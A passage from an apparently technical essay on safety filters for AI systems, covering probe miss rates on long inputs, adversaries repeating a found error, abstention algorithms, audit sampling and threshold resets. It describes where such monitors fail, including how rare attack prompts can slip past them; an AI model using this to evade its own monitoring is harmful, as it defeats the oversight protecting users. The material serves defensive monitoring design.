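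If a new kind of input had zero probability during training, no B exists. This can happen without any attack. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear mean probe on short inputs, and it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long inputs. Another probe, which takes the highest score within short windows of text, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones. Training a probe directly on long inputs reduced the share of long attacks missed to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A better function class and new data can therefore both help.

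There is also no useful B when someone searches for the student's errors. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. An input that was one in a trillion may then make up all of that person's traffic. A low average disagreement does not protect against this, however many random examples the student was trained on. Only a student with no errors, such as one that has recovered a linear teacher exactly, is safe from it.

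### What monitoring can restore

The operator can reduce the damage by using new traffic, even without labels. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm first trains a classifier as usual. It then searches for another classifier in the class that agrees with the first on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data can't show which is right, so the algorithm leaves those inputs unclassified. In a cascade, they would go to the teacher. The algorithm repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

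This can catch a repeated error because repetition makes the disagreement stand out. The algorithm needs the new inputs in batches, so for live traffic it is mainly useful for checking past inputs, for example once a day. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the errors among new inputs plus the share of ordinary inputs the algorithm rejects total at most about √(d/n), and they show that this is the best possible rate for the sum.

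Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recover the fast rate by giving each rejection a fixed cost c and minimizing the total loss. The expected loss is then at most

c·D + 2d·log₂(3n)/n,

where D is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The first term pays for rejecting inputs of a new kind. They also prove a version in which D counts only the probability in excess of B times the old one, and the second term is multiplied by B. If no input becomes more than B times as likely, only the second term remains.

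Both results assume that the labeling rule stays the same, which is true for a fixed teacher, and that the student's class contains that rule. If no classifier in the class matches the teacher exactly, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the best classifier in the class has error η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that is about 10%.

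These bounds are even less useful when harmful traffic is rare. With d = 1,000 and a billion examples, the second term in Kalai and Kanade's bound is 0.0063%. If the teacher flags 0.01% of traffic, the filter could still miss 63% of that traffic. The bound √(d/n) reaches 0.01% only with about 100 billion examples, so it gives little guarantee against an attacker whose prompts make up less than 0.01% of traffic.

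Fresh teacher labels give more direct information. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, the teacher would flag 0.01% of them, and the first stage misses 1% of those, or about one a day. Running the teacher on a random 1% of the exchanges that the first stage passes would then find a miss about once every 100 days. If a change in traffic raised the miss rate to 50%, this audit would find one about every two days. The audit adds about 0.01·c_T per exchange and reveals large failures quickly but small ones slowly.

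Confirming a low miss rate takes longer. If the teacher finds nothing to flag in 3 million randomly chosen exchanges that the first stage passed, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million passed exchanges is a miss. With a flag rate of 0.01%, this means a miss rate of at most about 1%. Llama Guard 3 would need ten days to run these checks at the recipe's speed.

When an audit reveals a problem, the operator can reset the threshold with a few hundred flagged examples from the new distribution, if the probe still scores them higher than most harmless traffic. Otherwise the probe needs retraining. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, developed a method that combines old and new examples when both harmful and harmless inputs have changed. With new examples alone, the excess miss rate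 falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of new harmful examples, and the excess false alarm rate falls the same way with the number of new harmless ones. The method does better than this if the old data are still informative, and about as well if they aren't. These errors are averages of a smooth loss rather than counts of wrong decisions, and the guarantee holds only until the distribution changes again.
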